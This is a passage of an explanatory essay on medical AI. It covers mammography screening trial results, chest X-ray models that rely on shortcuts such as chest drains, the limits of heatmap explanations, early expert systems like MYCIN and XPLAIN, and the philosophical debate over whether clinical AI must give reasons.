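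In the AI group, only examinations with the top risk score of 10 went to two radiologists. Lång and colleagues report that the radiologists could see every examination's score in their worklist and beside the image. Each suspicious spot the software marked also had its own score. The software flagged the riskiest 1% of examinations, and the radiologists had instructions to call those women back unless the finding was an obvious false alarm. The software did not give reasons for its scores, marks or flags.

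The main outcome was the rate of interval cancers, which are cancers that screening missed and doctors diagnosed between screening rounds or within two years of a woman's last one. They are a good test because their discovery doesn't depend on the software's or the radiologists' assessment. *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) had already reported the cancers that screening found and the number of readings, and Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* gives the raw counts of interval cancers.

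| | AI-supported | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |

MASAI was a non-inferiority trial, so the researchers decided beforehand how much worse the new procedure could be and still count as acceptable. They set the limit at 20% more interval cancers, a ratio of 1.20. The observed ratio was 0.88, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18, just within the limit. The data make it unlikely that AI-supported screening results in over 20% more interval cancers. They don't show that it results in fewer, since a difference of 11 cancers could easily be chance.

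Sensitivity is the share of all cancers that screening caught. For the AI group, that is 338 out of 338 + 82, or 80.5%. Most of the improvement comes from the 76 extra cancers found at screening, and only a little from the drop in interval cancers. Some of those extra cancers may be overdiagnosed, meaning they would never have made the woman ill. Sánchez points out that the trial measured neither overdiagnosis nor deaths. The types of cancer found are fairly reassuring, though, because 53 of the extra cancers were invasive, and about half of the other 23, which had not spread into the surrounding tissue, were high-grade. Specificity, the share of women without cancer whom screening correctly cleared, was the same in both groups, and radiologists did 44.2% fewer readings with AI.

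But a radiologist still read every scan, and most of the saving came from dropping the second reading where the score was low. MASAI compared two ways of using radiologists, so it provides little evidence of how the software would perform by itself. No group in the trial received reasons along with the scores, so the results don't show whether reasons would have helped.

Other studies come closer to testing AI alone. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* reviews several, including ScreenTrustCAD, in which AI alone found 0.98 times as many cancers as standard reading (confidence interval 0.93 to 1.04). Sánchez describes a trial of software that screens for diabetic eye disease without a specialist checking its results. Among 900 people with diabetes, it had a sensitivity of 87.2% and a specificity of 90.7%, which met the targets agreed for the FDA.

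### When the answer key is late or wrong

The MASAI trial had unusually good ground truth, but it took years to collect. Doctors don't take a biopsy after a clear mammogram, just as they don't when a model calls a mole benign, so a missed cancer is found only when the woman falls ill or returns for her next screening. The last women joined the trial in December 2022, and the two-year follow-up was complete by December 2025. A hospital that wanted to buy the software in the meantime had to decide without the main result, and a developer can easily replace a version of its software before a follow-up that long is finished.

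Chest X-rays have a worse problem, because the labels used to test accuracy are often wrong. The large public collections hold hundreds of thousands of images, far too many for radiologists to relabel by hand. *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence* (Rafferty and Rajan, 2025) explains that the labels mostly come from programs that search radiologists' written reports for the names of diseases. These programs handle negation badly. In one example, the radiologist concluded that there was "No focal consolidation to suggest pneumonia", and the program labelled the image as pneumonia. Two radiologists who reviewed a sample of the labels disagreed with a substantial number of them.

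A model trained on these labels and tested on more of them can therefore score well partly because it has learned the labelling program's mistakes. It can also score lower for spotting a disease that the program missed. A high score on these labels is much weaker evidence of accuracy than a high score against biopsies.

### The tube in the X-ray

Good labels still don't guarantee that the model has learned to recognise the disease. In a pneumothorax, or collapsed lung, air leaks into the space between the lung and the chest wall. Doctors often treat it with a chest drain, a tube that lets the air out, so many X-rays labelled "pneumothorax" show a patient who already has a drain.

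*Look What the Probes Dragged In! Real-World Chest X-ray Shortcuts in MedCLIP* (Pedersen, Sydendal and colleagues, 2026) describes an early case in which Oakden-Rayner and colleagues examined a network trained on X-rays from the National Institutes of Health (NIH) hospital in Maryland. They measured its AUROC, which is the chance that a model gives a higher score to a random patient with the disease than to a random patient without it. Random guessing gets 0.5 and a perfect model gets 1. The network got 0.940 on images with drains and 0.770 on images without them, so it did better on patients whose doctors had already found the problem than on those who most needed a diagnosis.

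The drain is a shortcut, a feature that predicts the right label in the test data but is irrelevant to the real question. An ordinary test doesn't reveal the shortcut because the test images come from the same hospital and show the same drains.

Later work suggests that the problem is common. *RoentMod* (2025) presents a program that paints a disease onto an existing X-ray. The study added a disease to disease-free images and checked whether models' scores for all the other diseases changed. They changed in every model tested. Adding fluid in the lungs, for instance, changed the score for a hernia. Even in the most robust model, adding a lung mass raised the scores for every other finding by 20 to 58 percentiles.

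The developers conclude that all the models probably use shortcuts. The evidence isn't conclusive, because certain diseases do tend to occur together, and a painted disease may alter the image in ways a real one wouldn't. Still, it is hard to think of a good medical reason for a lung mass to raise the score for every disease.

### The same model at another hospital

If a model has learned something peculiar to one hospital, its accuracy should drop at another. Rafferty and Rajan trained seven network designs on each of four public image collections and tested them on the other three. The results were mostly poor. One network trained on the NIH images had an AUROC of 0.921 on other NIH images but 0.516 on images from Stanford, barely better than chance.

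Another network, trained to name the collection an image came from, was almost always right, whereas guessing would be right a quarter of the time. Hospitals use different scanners, process their images differently and print different text in the corners of the images. The result shows that X-rays contain clues to the hospital they came from, but not that the diagnostic models use those clues.

Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026), in *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, got a much better result from a similar network. They too trained it on the NIH images and tested it on images from Stanford, and its average AUROC fell only from 0.857 to 0.824. On images from two hospitals in Hanoi, it rose from 0.829 to 0.893.

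The two studies disagree widely about a move from the NIH to Stanford, and the reason isn't clear. One difference is that Chapagai and colleagues scored the new images against the consensus of several radiologists, while Rafferty and Rajan used labels from the report-reading program. But a network that Rafferty and Rajan trained on Stanford's own images reached 0.848 against the program's labels, so bad labels probably don't fully explain the disagreement. Nobody could have predicted either outcome from the score at the first hospital.

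The studies do agree that a cutoff chosen at one hospital tends to work poorly at another. A model produces a score, and someone has to choose the cutoff above which the score counts as a finding. At Stanford, Chapagai and colleagues' network still ranked patients with fluid in the lungs above other patients fairly well, with an AUROC of 0.83. With the cutoff chosen at the NIH, however, it caught only 0.8% of them, compared with 42.4% at the NIH. In Rafferty and Rajan's tests, the networks usually flagged too many patients instead. One network, moved from the NIH to a Boston hospital, caught 99.9% of the positive cases but also flagged 99.9% of the negative ones. A model can keep most of its ability to distinguish patients who have a condition from those who don't and still be useless until someone resets the cutoff using local cases.

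Mammography software may work better at new sites than these chest X-ray models did. Transpara's developers built it with examinations from several makes of machine in more than ten countries, while each chest X-ray model was trained on a single collection. But MASAI used one make of mammography machine, and its 16 radiologists all worked at one site in Malmö. Kristina Lång, who led the trial, told Lund University that many Swedish regions have begun to adopt the method and that getting started mostly means adding the software to existing IT systems. The chest X-ray results suggest also checking that a score of 10 still identifies the riskiest tenth of the women in the new region.

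### What a heatmap can show

Heatmaps can catch some shortcuts without testing the model at a new hospital. If a heatmap highlights text in the corner of an X-ray, anyone can see that something is wrong. A chest drain is harder to catch because the tube runs through the same space in which the air collects. You would expect the heatmap to highlight that space whether the model detects collapsed lungs or tubes.

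The way people make heatmaps explains why they can't separate the two. Grad-CAM is one of the most common methods. In the convolutional network that Chapagai and colleagues used, the last stage divides the X-ray into a grid of 10 by 10 cells and produces 1,024 numbers for each cell. Each number measures how strongly some learned feature is present at that spot. To score a finding such as pneumothorax, the network multiplies each of the 1,024 numbers by a weight for that finding and adds up the products, which gives one value per cell. Call these values v₁ to v₁₀₀. The score is their average plus a constant b:

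score = (v₁ + v₂ + … + v₁₀₀) / 100 + b

Grad-CAM colours each cell according to its v, leaving out negative values. The heatmap therefore shows how the score is spread over the image. A cell with a value of 30 is much brighter than a neighbour with a value of 2 because it contributed more to the score. But that 30 is calculated from 1,024 products, and the heatmap doesn't show which of them were large. The large ones might reflect the edge of the lung, the tube, or something nobody has a name for.

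This also means a heatmap is poor at exposing false alarms. Chapagai and colleagues point out that a model raises a confident false alarm when it picks up a lot of apparent evidence for a disease, and that this evidence usually lies in the chest, as it would in a real case.

### Whether heatmaps track the model at all

Some heatmaps have a more basic fault in that they depend little on the model. Researchers check for this by replacing some of the network's learned weights with random numbers and remaking the map. If the map barely changes, it must mostly reflect the image, for instance by tracing outlines, and can't be evidence of what the network learned. Chapagai and colleagues cite earlier work in which some heatmap methods failed this test.

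The researchers' own Grad-CAM maps passed the randomisation test. When the researchers randomised the final layer of the convolutional network, the correlation between the old and new maps was only 0.03. The maps therefore depended on what the network had learned, and the researchers could ask whether the maps were useful.

One test was whether the brightest point fell inside the area that radiologists had outlined. On the Stanford images it did for 57.5% of findings, compared with 88.8% for other radiologists who marked the same findings. The rate for the brightest point depended heavily on the disease. It was 96.4% for enlarged hearts, which are hard to miss, in the NIH images and 5.3% for thickening of the lung's lining in the Hanoi images.

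The more important test was whether a heatmap could help someone spot a wrong answer. For each map, the researchers took the share of the colour that fell on the chest and divided it by the chest's share of the image. They then measured how well this ratio separated the model's correct flags from its false alarms, on a scale where 0.5 is chance. For the convolutional network at the NIH, the ratio scored 0.484, while the model's own confidence scored 0.646. The ratio did better in Hanoi, at 0.618, but confidence still scored higher, at 0.685.

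Adding the heatmap number to an error detector built from the model's confidence didn't help either. Across all the hospitals and both of their models, the researchers could rule out an improvement of more than 0.011. In Hanoi the addition made the convolutional network's detector worse. Among flags with similar confidence, those with more colour on the chest were wrong slightly more often at the NIH but right more often in Hanoi, so a rule learned from the NIH data was backwards in Hanoi.

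These results are discouraging for anyone who wants an automatic check, but the measure is crude. A map that highlighted a chest drain would score as well as one that highlighted the air around it, because both are in the chest. A radiologist looking at the same map might notice more, but Chapagai and colleagues didn't test that. She would also have to decide which map to believe, because LIME and Grad-CAM maps for the same network agreed only weakly on how much of the evidence lay in the chest.

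### More testing, or a look inside

Someone who thinks accuracy is enough can reply that all of this calls for better testing and has little to do with explanation, and they would be largely right. Testing at a new hospital would have exposed the useless cutoffs at once, even if no one understood the networks.

Accepting a system on tested accuracy requires somebody to run the test, because ordinary use may not reveal the system's failures. Sánchez describes a model for predicting sepsis that hundreds of American hospitals used before anyone evaluated it independently. When researchers checked it against 38,455 hospital stays, they found that it had missed two-thirds of the sepsis cases and that about 88% of its alerts were false. Doctors see alerts one patient at a time, so they would have trouble noticing such a pattern.

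A hospital can also watch for doubtful answers as they come in. Confidence was the most reliable signal Chapagai and colleagues found. In Hanoi, keeping only the more confident half of the convolutional network's flags cut the share of false alarms from 56.6% to 42.1%. That helps, but it still leaves many false alarms and requires setting aside half the flags.

Another safeguard is a second reader, who helps most if she judges independently. Sánchez reports an experiment in which ten British radiologists read 60 mammograms with and without AI. On the cancers that the software had missed, their median sensitivity was 71% without the software and 39% with it. The study was small and deliberately included many errors, so the drop in a real clinic may be much smaller. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes a safer arrangement, which ScreenTrustCAD used. Two radiologists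 read each mammogram without knowing the AI's result, and any examination with a high enough AI score went to a joint discussion even if neither had flagged it. In MASAI, by contrast, the second reader could see the score and the first reader's verdict.

Reliance on chest drains is harder to catch by testing, because every hospital has them. A network that relies on drains could do as well in a new hospital as in the old one, and pass. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues exposed this weakness by splitting the test images according to whether a drain was visible. That is still a test of accuracy, and it requires no knowledge of the network's internals. But somebody first has to suspect the drains, and the images could be split in many other ways.

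Looking inside a model can help researchers suspect that it relies on a shortcut. Pedersen and colleagues studied MedCLIP, a model trained on X-rays and medical reports. They attached 17 small classifiers, called probes, at successive stages of its image network and trained each one to detect pneumothorax from the information available at that stage. The probes' confidence stayed low until the thirteenth stage and then rose. Among patients without a pneumothorax, confidence ended up higher for those with a drain. Earlier researchers had seen a similar late rise when they planted an artificial shortcut, such as a red square, in the training images.

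This is weak evidence that MedCLIP relies on drains. Overall, AUROC was only slightly higher with drains (0.840) than without (0.812). Some of the drain labels came from another program, and when the researchers checked five images, three that the program had labelled "no drain" did contain one. To find out whether MedCLIP relies on drains, someone would have to label the images accurately and repeat the split test.

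Inspection and testing therefore work best together. Inspection suggests which patients to test the model on separately, and the test shows whether the suspicion was right. The developer needs this account of the internals, but a woman whose mammogram scored 10 would learn very little from a graph of probe confidence, and her biopsy result will be back within days.

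## Why clinical diagnosis is held to need stated reasons

A suspicious mammogram leads to a biopsy, but a doctor with a feverish or confused patient has dozens of possible tests to choose from and often has to start treatment before knowing the cause. Researchers began building programs to help with such cases in the 1970s, and soon came to believe that doctors would want reasons along with the advice.

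### How MYCIN answered "why" and "how"

MYCIN, a program for diagnosing blood infections, started with a goal, such as identifying the bacterium in a patient's blood culture, and searched for rules that could achieve it. If it had not established whether a rule's conditions held, doing so became a new goal, which it pursued by trying more rules or by asking the doctor. It kept a record of all these goals and rules.

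MYCIN's explanations began as a debugging aid. According to *Explanation as a Topic of AI Research*, Edward Shortliffe, who developed MYCIN, added a command that displayed the current rule as computer code, and his colleagues realised that doctors could use the same rule in English. The rules were fairly easy to translate because they used only 60 basic building blocks, each with its own English template, as Scott, Clancey and colleagues explain in *Methods for Generating Explanations*.

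In a sample session, MYCIN prompts the doctor to enter whether the patient caught the infection in hospital, and the doctor types WHY. MYCIN then displays its current goal, which is to find the organism's category. It has already established that the organism is rod-shaped, is gram-negative (a result of a standard stain), and can grow with or without oxygen. If the infection also began outside hospital, a rule gives strong evidence (0.8, where 1 would be certainty) that the organism belongs to a family of gut bacteria.

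If the user types WHY again, MYCIN moves up a level and shows that the category will help identify the organism. Typing HOW moves down a level, to the basis for a finding. For the stain, MYCIN displays "You said so," because the user entered that result. For the oxygen finding, it cites another rule.

MYCIN's explanations were faithful because the rules it printed were the ones it had used. A doctor could trace any conclusion back to a rule or to something she had typed and, if the conclusion was wrong, find the mistake.

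### Why replaying the rules was not enough

One of MYCIN's rules was not to prescribe the antibiotic tetracycline to children under seven. The rule omits the reason, which is that the drug discolours young children's teeth, as Southwick (1991) notes in *Explaining reasoning*. A doctor who sees only the rule can't tell whether it protects the child's life or only the child's appearance, so she can't judge whether a dangerous infection would justify an exception. *The Epistemology of a Rule-Based Expert System* argues more generally that such rules condense knowledge about disease, and that only this deeper knowledge can support them.

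In *Explaining and Justifying Expert Consulting Programs*, Swartout (1981) tried to solve this problem for a program that recommended doses of digitalis. Digitalis strengthens and steadies the heartbeat, but a helpful dose is close to a poisonous one. In the spring of 1979, he had medical students and fellows run the program and ask questions aloud. One asked why it recommended temporarily reducing the dose. Swartout had to answer the question himself, explaining that the patient was about to have surgery, which can increase sensitivity to the drug.

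The program could only replay its steps, such as setting a "factor of reduction" to 0.75 if the patient's blood calcium was above 10. For a patient with an underactive thyroid, it reported adding the condition to one list, removing it from another, and setting a factor to 0.67. This record was accurate but mostly bookkeeping, and it didn't explain why the condition called for a smaller dose. The programmer had needed to know the reason to write the code, but the code ran without it. Swartout compares this to baking a cake without knowing why the recipe includes baking powder.

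His solution was XPLAIN, a system that wrote the dosing program from two kinds of medical knowledge. The first was causes and effects. High calcium, low potassium and digitalis can each make other parts of the heart take over from its natural pacemaker, which may lead to a deadly rhythm. The second was general principles, such as giving less of a drug if the patient has a condition that adds to one of its dangers. XPLAIN searched the causes for conditions that fitted this principle, found high calcium and low potassium, and wrote a step to check for each. It also recorded where each step came from, so if a doctor asked why the program needed the potassium level, it could explain that low potassium and digitalis can both lead to the same dangerous rhythm, and that it would lower the dose if potassium was low.

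This explanation is a justification, not only a replay of the program's steps, because it relies on facts about the heart that a cardiologist could dispute without knowing anything about the program. It is also faithful to how the program works, because XPLAIN derived the program from those facts. A language model's stated reasons are not guaranteed to reflect how it reached its answer.

Doctors at the time seemed to agree that reasons mattered. Around 1980, for *An Analysis of Physicians' Attitudes*, Teach and Shortliffe asked 146 physicians to rate 15 possible demands on a diagnostic program from −2 (unimportant) to +2 (important). Being able to explain its decisions rated highest, at 1.42, while never making an incorrect diagnosis scored −0.45. The physicians may still have cared about accuracy, since a doctor who accepts that every consultant is sometimes wrong would also give infallibility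 a low score. The sample wasn't typical, because 85 of the physicians had signed up for a course on medical computing.

*Explanation as a Topic of AI Research* argues that physicians have to understand why a recommendation is appropriate because they are morally and legally responsible for what they do. This argument is still persuasive, and the FDA's condition that clinicians be able to review the basis for a recommendation reflects a similar concern.

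### What a doctor can do with reasons

Suppose an 81-year-old woman arrives at an emergency department after three days of nausea, vomiting and confusion. Her pulse is 44. Blood tests show poor kidney function and low potassium. A language model reads her record and produces a differential diagnosis with a stomach infection first, a urinary infection second and a small stroke third.

If the doctor gets only that list, she can agree with it or not. But suppose the list also comes with reasons for the model's first choice: vomiting has dehydrated the patient, dehydration would explain the kidney results and the confusion, and none of the patient's listed medicines would cause these symptoms.

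The doctor notices that the reasons leave out the pulse, though dehydration usually makes the heart beat faster. The doctor also finds no mention in the record of diarrhoea or a fever, either of which would make a stomach infection more likely.

She can also see that the last reason depends on the list of medicines being complete. She asks the patient's daughter, who has brought a bag of tablets from another clinic. It contains a diuretic and digoxin, a form of digitalis. Neither drug was in the record, so the model couldn't have taken them into account.

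Digoxin poisoning would explain the nausea, confusion and slow pulse. The kidneys clear the drug, so it builds up when they work poorly. The diuretic could account for the low potassium, which makes the heart more sensitive to digoxin.

The doctor can now choose a test that distinguishes between the two explanations. Both predict vomiting, so examining the stomach would help little, but a digoxin level and an ECG would be much more useful. The reasons also help her interpret the result. With potassium this low, a digoxin level in the usual range wouldn't rule out poisoning.

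Finally, she can tell the patient that her heart tablets built up because her kidneys had slowed down, and that every clinic she visits needs to know about them. This explanation may prevent it from happening again, whereas hearing only that a computer had ranked the diagnosis first would not.

A careful doctor might have asked about other tablets anyway, but the reasons helped this doctor see which assumption to check. They could also have misled a doctor in a hurry, who might have read a fluent paragraph about dehydration and looked no further. Experiments could measure how often each of these happens.

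### Accurate models and accurate decisions

In most hospitals a model's answer has no effect until somebody acts on it. This is the basis of Buijsman's main argument that even if only outcomes matter, they depend on the model and the person together.

In one experiment, people judged whether hotel reviews were fake. They were right 55.5% of the time without help and 53.9% of the time with advice from a system that was 86% accurate. When they disagreed with the system, they usually kept their own answer. In another study, 181 professional recruiters assessed job candidates. Those given an 85% accurate system did worse than those given a 75% accurate one, apparently because they made less effort. So people can waste good advice by ignoring it or by trusting it too much. Neither study involved doctors, who know far more about diagnosis than most people know about fake reviews.

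Buijsman thinks good reasons should help with both problems. People more readily accept that a system is right when they can see that it used the right facts, and checking an argument takes less effort than working out the answer from scratch. He admits that the evidence is limited and that the usual post hoc methods have made little difference.

*The Virtues of Interpretable Medical AI* (Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard, 2023) applies the same idea to medicine. Experts often reject an algorithm's advice after seeing it make even minor mistakes, especially if they find it opaque. Rejecting it may be irrational, but an accurate model that doctors refuse to use helps no patients, so developers have a reason to build one that doctors understand.

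They also think the preference can be reasonable. In a study they cite, some pathologists wanted a model only to point out suspicious areas of an image. One said the model didn't have to be very accurate for this, since the pathologist would interpret the area anyway. For such a user, knowing why the model chose an area may be more useful than a slightly better score.

Hatherley and colleagues don't think a heatmap is enough, though. If a physician disagrees with the risk score for a breast scan, seeing which regions influenced the score gives her little reason to change her mind.

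### London's objection

Hatherley and colleagues were replying to the philosopher Alex John London, who argued in 2019 that proven accuracy should come before explanation in medicine. London thinks that people who demand explanations are mistakenly thinking of experts like structural engineers, who can explain why a bridge will stand because they know nearly all the relevant causes. Doctors don't understand the body that well. Like Nigam Shah, London points out that doctors can be right to use drugs they don't fully understand. They prescribed aspirin for pain for almost a century before anyone knew how it worked, and have used lithium to stabilise mood for decades although its mechanism is still uncertain.

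Explanations have also misled doctors. Surgeons long treated breast cancer with radical mastectomy because they believed that removing as much tissue as possible would stop the cancer from coming back. The theory was plausible, and many women had disfiguring operations before clinical trials showed it was wrong. Researchers also had good reasons to expect that beta-carotene, which the body turns into vitamin A, would help prevent lung cancer. They stopped a large trial early because the people taking it with a form of vitamin A got more cancer and died more often. In both cases, a doctor could have given the patient a clear and sensible explanation for a harmful treatment.

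London adds that doctors' own judgement is often opaque, for instance when they decide a standard treatment is too risky for a frail patient. Hinton said the same of radiologists. Researchers can at least measure a model's accuracy and improve it. If they choose a less accurate model because it is easier to understand, some patients will be misdiagnosed as a result. London calls a blanket preference for simpler models "a lethal prejudice".

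The best-known argument against opaque medical models concerns a program that predicted deaths from pneumonia. It rated patients with asthma as lower risk than others because hospitals sent them straight to intensive care, where the extra care kept more of them alive. Using the program to decide whom to send home could have killed people. London replies that the prediction was correct for patients receiving the care they normally received, and that the mistake would be to use it for a question it hadn't been tested on. A model that people can read could even make this mistake more tempting, because they may take its associations for causes.

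London is right about what the program predicted, but a doctor who read "low risk, because the patient has asthma" would immediately suspect a mistake. She would have no such warning from a risk score alone.

### Unknown mechanisms and missing reasons

The examples of aspirin and lithium are weaker than they look, because a doctor who doesn't know how a drug works can still have reasons for prescribing it. A psychiatrist who chooses lithium can't explain its chemistry, but she can describe the patient's episodes of mania, say why they point to bipolar disorder, and cite trials in which lithium prevented relapses. A colleague could dispute any of these reasons. An opaque diagnostic model that gives only a label leaves out much more than the psychiatrist does, including which of the patient's symptoms support the diagnosis.

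Hatherley and colleagues accept that the comparison with drugs defeats the case for banning opaque models. But they argue that the comparison doesn't show that reasons are worthless, and that an accurate model doesn't necessarily benefit patients. A drug trial measures what happens to people who take the drug, while most tests of diagnostic models count correct answers. London asks for trials that compare models with ordinary care and measure outcomes that matter to patients. A high score on old records wouldn't meet that standard, so the two sides disagree less about evidence than their language suggests.

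Hatherley and colleagues also question whether doctors must choose between accuracy and understanding. They cite the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin, who argues that simple models can perform about as well as neural networks when the data consist of meaningful facts, as medical records often do. People who understand a model can also improve it more easily. Her argument is less helpful for a differential diagnosis based on pages of free text.

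In 2025, Blackman and Veerapen reviewed 34 publications in *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability* and found no consensus and no trend towards one. One camp follows London, and the other follows the philosopher Luciano Floridi, who wants to add explainability to the four traditional principles of medical ethics (justice, respecting autonomy, doing good, and avoiding harm).

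The review mostly takes London's side. One of its arguments is mathematical. Let A be the set of all possible models for a task and E the subset that people can understand. Since every member of E is also in A,

best accuracy in E ≤ best accuracy in A

so requiring explanations can never raise the best achievable accuracy and may lower it. This is true, but it doesn't show that there is any loss, because the two sides can be equal. It also concerns the best possible models, which may be quite different from the ones developers manage to build. And if the aim is for the doctor and the model to be right together, the best member of A could well be one that gives reasons.

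Blackman and Veerapen also compare opaque models with two ordinary kinds of diagnosis. A disease is idiopathic if nobody knows its cause, and doctors make a diagnosis of exclusion by ruling out everything else. Blackman and Veerapen see no special problem with consent after a diagnosis from an opaque model, because patients already consent to treatment after both of these. But a doctor who makes a diagnosis of exclusion can list the diseases she considered and the test that ruled out each one, and another doctor can point out a disease she missed. Doctors can usually give reasons for diagnosing an idiopathic disease too, even though they don't know why the patient has it.

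Their most convincing point is that a doctor can treat an opaque model as one opinion among several and base her decision on reasons of her own, whereas critics often write as if the model would decide alone. They think a doctor with other information can therefore manage without the model's reasons, and that a doctor with nothing else to go on couldn't assess them. This leaves out an important case, the doctor who could assess a reason she hasn't thought of. A physician who has never considered scurvy may know more than enough to assess the argument for it once someone mentions the patient's gums, bypass and diet.

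### When the model is right more often than the doctor

When London wrote, the usual worry was that explainable models would be less accurate than opaque ones. Microsoft's study of MAI-DxO, published in *Science* in October 2026, shows that diagnostic models have since become much more accurate. In the study, the system and generalist physicians worked through simulated cases by asking questions and ordering tests. Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026) gives the results.

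| Cases | MAI-DxO | Physicians |
|---|---|---|
| Very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* | 83% | 36% |
| More typical emergency cases | 80% | 47% |

The physicians had reference materials for the very hard cases, which would challenge almost any generalist. The gap is smaller on more typical cases but still large.

Results like these make it riskier for a doctor to overrule the model. In 100 of the hardest cases, MAI-DxO would get about 83 right and 17 wrong. If a doctor corrects 8 of the wrong answers, she improves on the model only if she changes fewer than 8 of its right answers to wrong ones. If she went with her own diagnosis every time, she would be right in about 36 cases. The model's reasons help her catch errors only if they help her tell its wrong answers from its right ones, and she may not be able to do that when she finds the case very hard.

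The results are weaker evidence about cases where facts are missing from the record. In a simulation, the answers come from a prepared case and nobody has to think of asking the daughter about a bag of tablets, whereas in a hospital someone has to examine the patient and notice what she leaves out and when the notes are wrong. A model can't take account of a drug that nobody has told it about, however accurate it is. The study also involved no actual treatment, so it can't show whether patients would do better.

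An accurate model also no longer has to come without an argument, since a language model can write one for any diagnosis. London's choice between an accurate model and an understandable one has therefore been partly replaced by two questions: how good the written reasons are, and whether they played any part in producing the diagnosis.

Buijsman suggests a way of using accurate models without depending on their reasons. He describes a system for sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, that proposes possible diagnoses and the tests that would best reduce the uncertainty. The doctor, not the system, decides whether the patient has sepsis, based on test results that she knows how to interpret and can explain to others. Similarly, in the scurvy case, a physician could have ordered the vitamin C test on the model's suggestion alone and then used the result to justify the diagnosis.

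Checking a diagnosis with a test works well when the test is cheap, safe and decisive. If the next step is a brain biopsy, the doctor needs good reasons before she orders it. Some conditions, such as migraine, have no decisive test, so the doctor relies mostly on reasoning from the patient's symptoms.

### What physicians say they want

*Do I Trust the AI?* (Xu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) studied how physicians judge a model's reasoning. Language models and doctors each worked through nine cases by questioning a virtual patient, giving a diagnosis with their reasoning, and proposing treatment. The researchers first asked 11 physicians what makes such an analysis good, and their answers included logical questioning, a correct diagnosis that also covers complications and alternatives, sound reasoning, and suitable treatment. Another 37 physicians then scored and ranked the analyses.

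The physicians in the first group strongly supported asking for the reasoning because it showed how well someone had understood the case, but they didn't value it above a correct answer. One said that "if the diagnosis is wrong, even the clearest inquiry logic won't help." In the rankings, the best models beat most of the human doctors and did about as well as senior specialists. The analyses scored lowest on completeness, which includes covering complications and other possible conditions. A doctor would look for these gaps in the model's reasons.

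Physicians didn't always agree on which reasoning was good. On a scale from 0 to 1, their agreement fell below 0.3 for three cases, all rare conditions, even though they could see the reference answers while they scored. A doctor with a real patient has no reference answer, so she would probably find it even harder to tell good reasoning from bad, and she is most likely to want help with rare diseases.

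These physicians seem to care more about getting the right answer than respondents to the survey from around 1980 did. But the two studies used different questions, and respondents to the older one never had to choose between a correct diagnosis and a well-explained one. Together, the studies suggest that physicians want reasons as well as accuracy and would not accept reasons in place of accuracy.

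### Choosing a treatment

One physician in the study by Xu and colleagues thought it less important to judge the treatment plan because the diagnosis often determines it. That's true of scurvy, which doctors treat with vitamin C. But in many cases, two people with the same diagnosis can reasonably choose different treatments because they want different things.

In breast cancer, for example, trials showed that smaller operations were no worse for survival than radical mastectomy. Those results don't determine whether a woman should keep her breast, which usually means radiotherapy afterwards, or have the whole breast removed and perhaps avoid radiotherapy. The choice depends on how she feels about losing the breast, how easily she can get to a hospital every day for weeks, and how much she would worry about the cancer returning.

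A model might recommend drug A over drug B for a cancer patient. It predicts that 90% of patients like her will be alive in five years with A and 87% with B, but that A will leave one in five with permanently numb fingers. The recommendation combines these forecasts with a judgement that three extra percentage points of survival are worth the risk of numbness, and a professional violinist might disagree with that judgement. Researchers can test the forecasts by following enough patients, but this won't show whether the judgement was right for this patient.

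Buijsman cites Chan's argument that doctors must be able to explain diagnoses and treatment recommendations to respect a patient's autonomy. The argument is stronger for treatment recommendations than for diagnoses. A patient who hears only that the model is usually right about infections can still get the correct antibiotic. But suppose a violinist is choosing between treatments A and B. She could accept the model's survival figures for both because of its record, but unless someone tells her that A can cause numbness, she can't know that she would have chosen B.

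## Reasons for the conclusion or an account of the model's internals

A violinist choosing between two cancer treatments needs to know that one of them can numb her fingers. It is less clear that she needs to know whether that risk influenced the model's recommendation. Some philosophers think people who want AI decisions explained should ask for good reasons instead of asking what happened inside the model. Others reply that reasons that played no part in a bad decision can make it look justified.

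### Good reasons and actual reasons

A person's motivating reasons, which move her to act, can differ from the normative reasons that would justify the act. Babic and colleagues give the example of John, who thinks he may have caught a blood-borne disease. He gives blood at a donation van at his university because he knows the service will test it and tell him the result, and he can't be bothered to see his doctor. These reasons explain his donation but don't justify it, because his doctor could have run the test without putting anyone at risk. Patients' need for blood was a good reason to donate, but it played no part in his decision.

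The reason someone made a decision can also justify it. If a lender refuses a loan because the applicant can't afford the repayments, that fact both motivated the refusal and justifies it.

An account of a model's internals is meant to describe what in the input and the computation produced the output. Those causes are the closest thing a model has to motives in the ordinary sense.

Babic and colleagues argue that justifying a decision requires only normative reasons, and they give two cases. In one, a neural network uses patients' health records to predict when they will die. The hard question is whether to tell patients the prediction at all, and describing how the network made it doesn't answer that question. In the other, a model decides who gets scarce donor organs. People want to know whether the resulting distribution is fair, which is a matter for moral argument.

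Suppose a patient called Tom learns that a model has put him low in the queue for a kidney, and he demands to know why. Babic and colleagues think that the weights from LIME would give him neither kind of reason. The weights come from an approximation of the model, so they aren't what caused its decision, and the method that produced them takes no account of fairness. Babic and colleagues would rather compare Tom's need, his chance of a successful transplant and the years he would gain with those of other patients. They might also insist that his race and religion should never affect the decision.

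That last condition is a problem for their argument, because whether Tom's race was a factor in the decision is a fact about how the model made it. The same problem arises in their most extreme example, a queue of 50 white and 50 Black patients. The white patients are older and in worse health but hold the first 50 places, and Tom, who is Black, is 57th. Babic and colleagues find this order hard to justify. They allow that someone might try if the places came from a random draw, but that defence requires knowing whether there was one.

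Some normative reasons concern the procedure. Babic and colleagues accept this when they say that a justification can rest on the process, the outcomes or both. *Metanormative Theory for RL-Based Moral Agents* (2026) quotes a definition from a survey of the field that also allows for it, on which a justification explains why a decision is a good one and "may or may not" do so by explaining how it was made. But Tom needs a true answer to the fairly simple question of whether his race made a difference, not the network's weights.

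### What an appeals judge ignores

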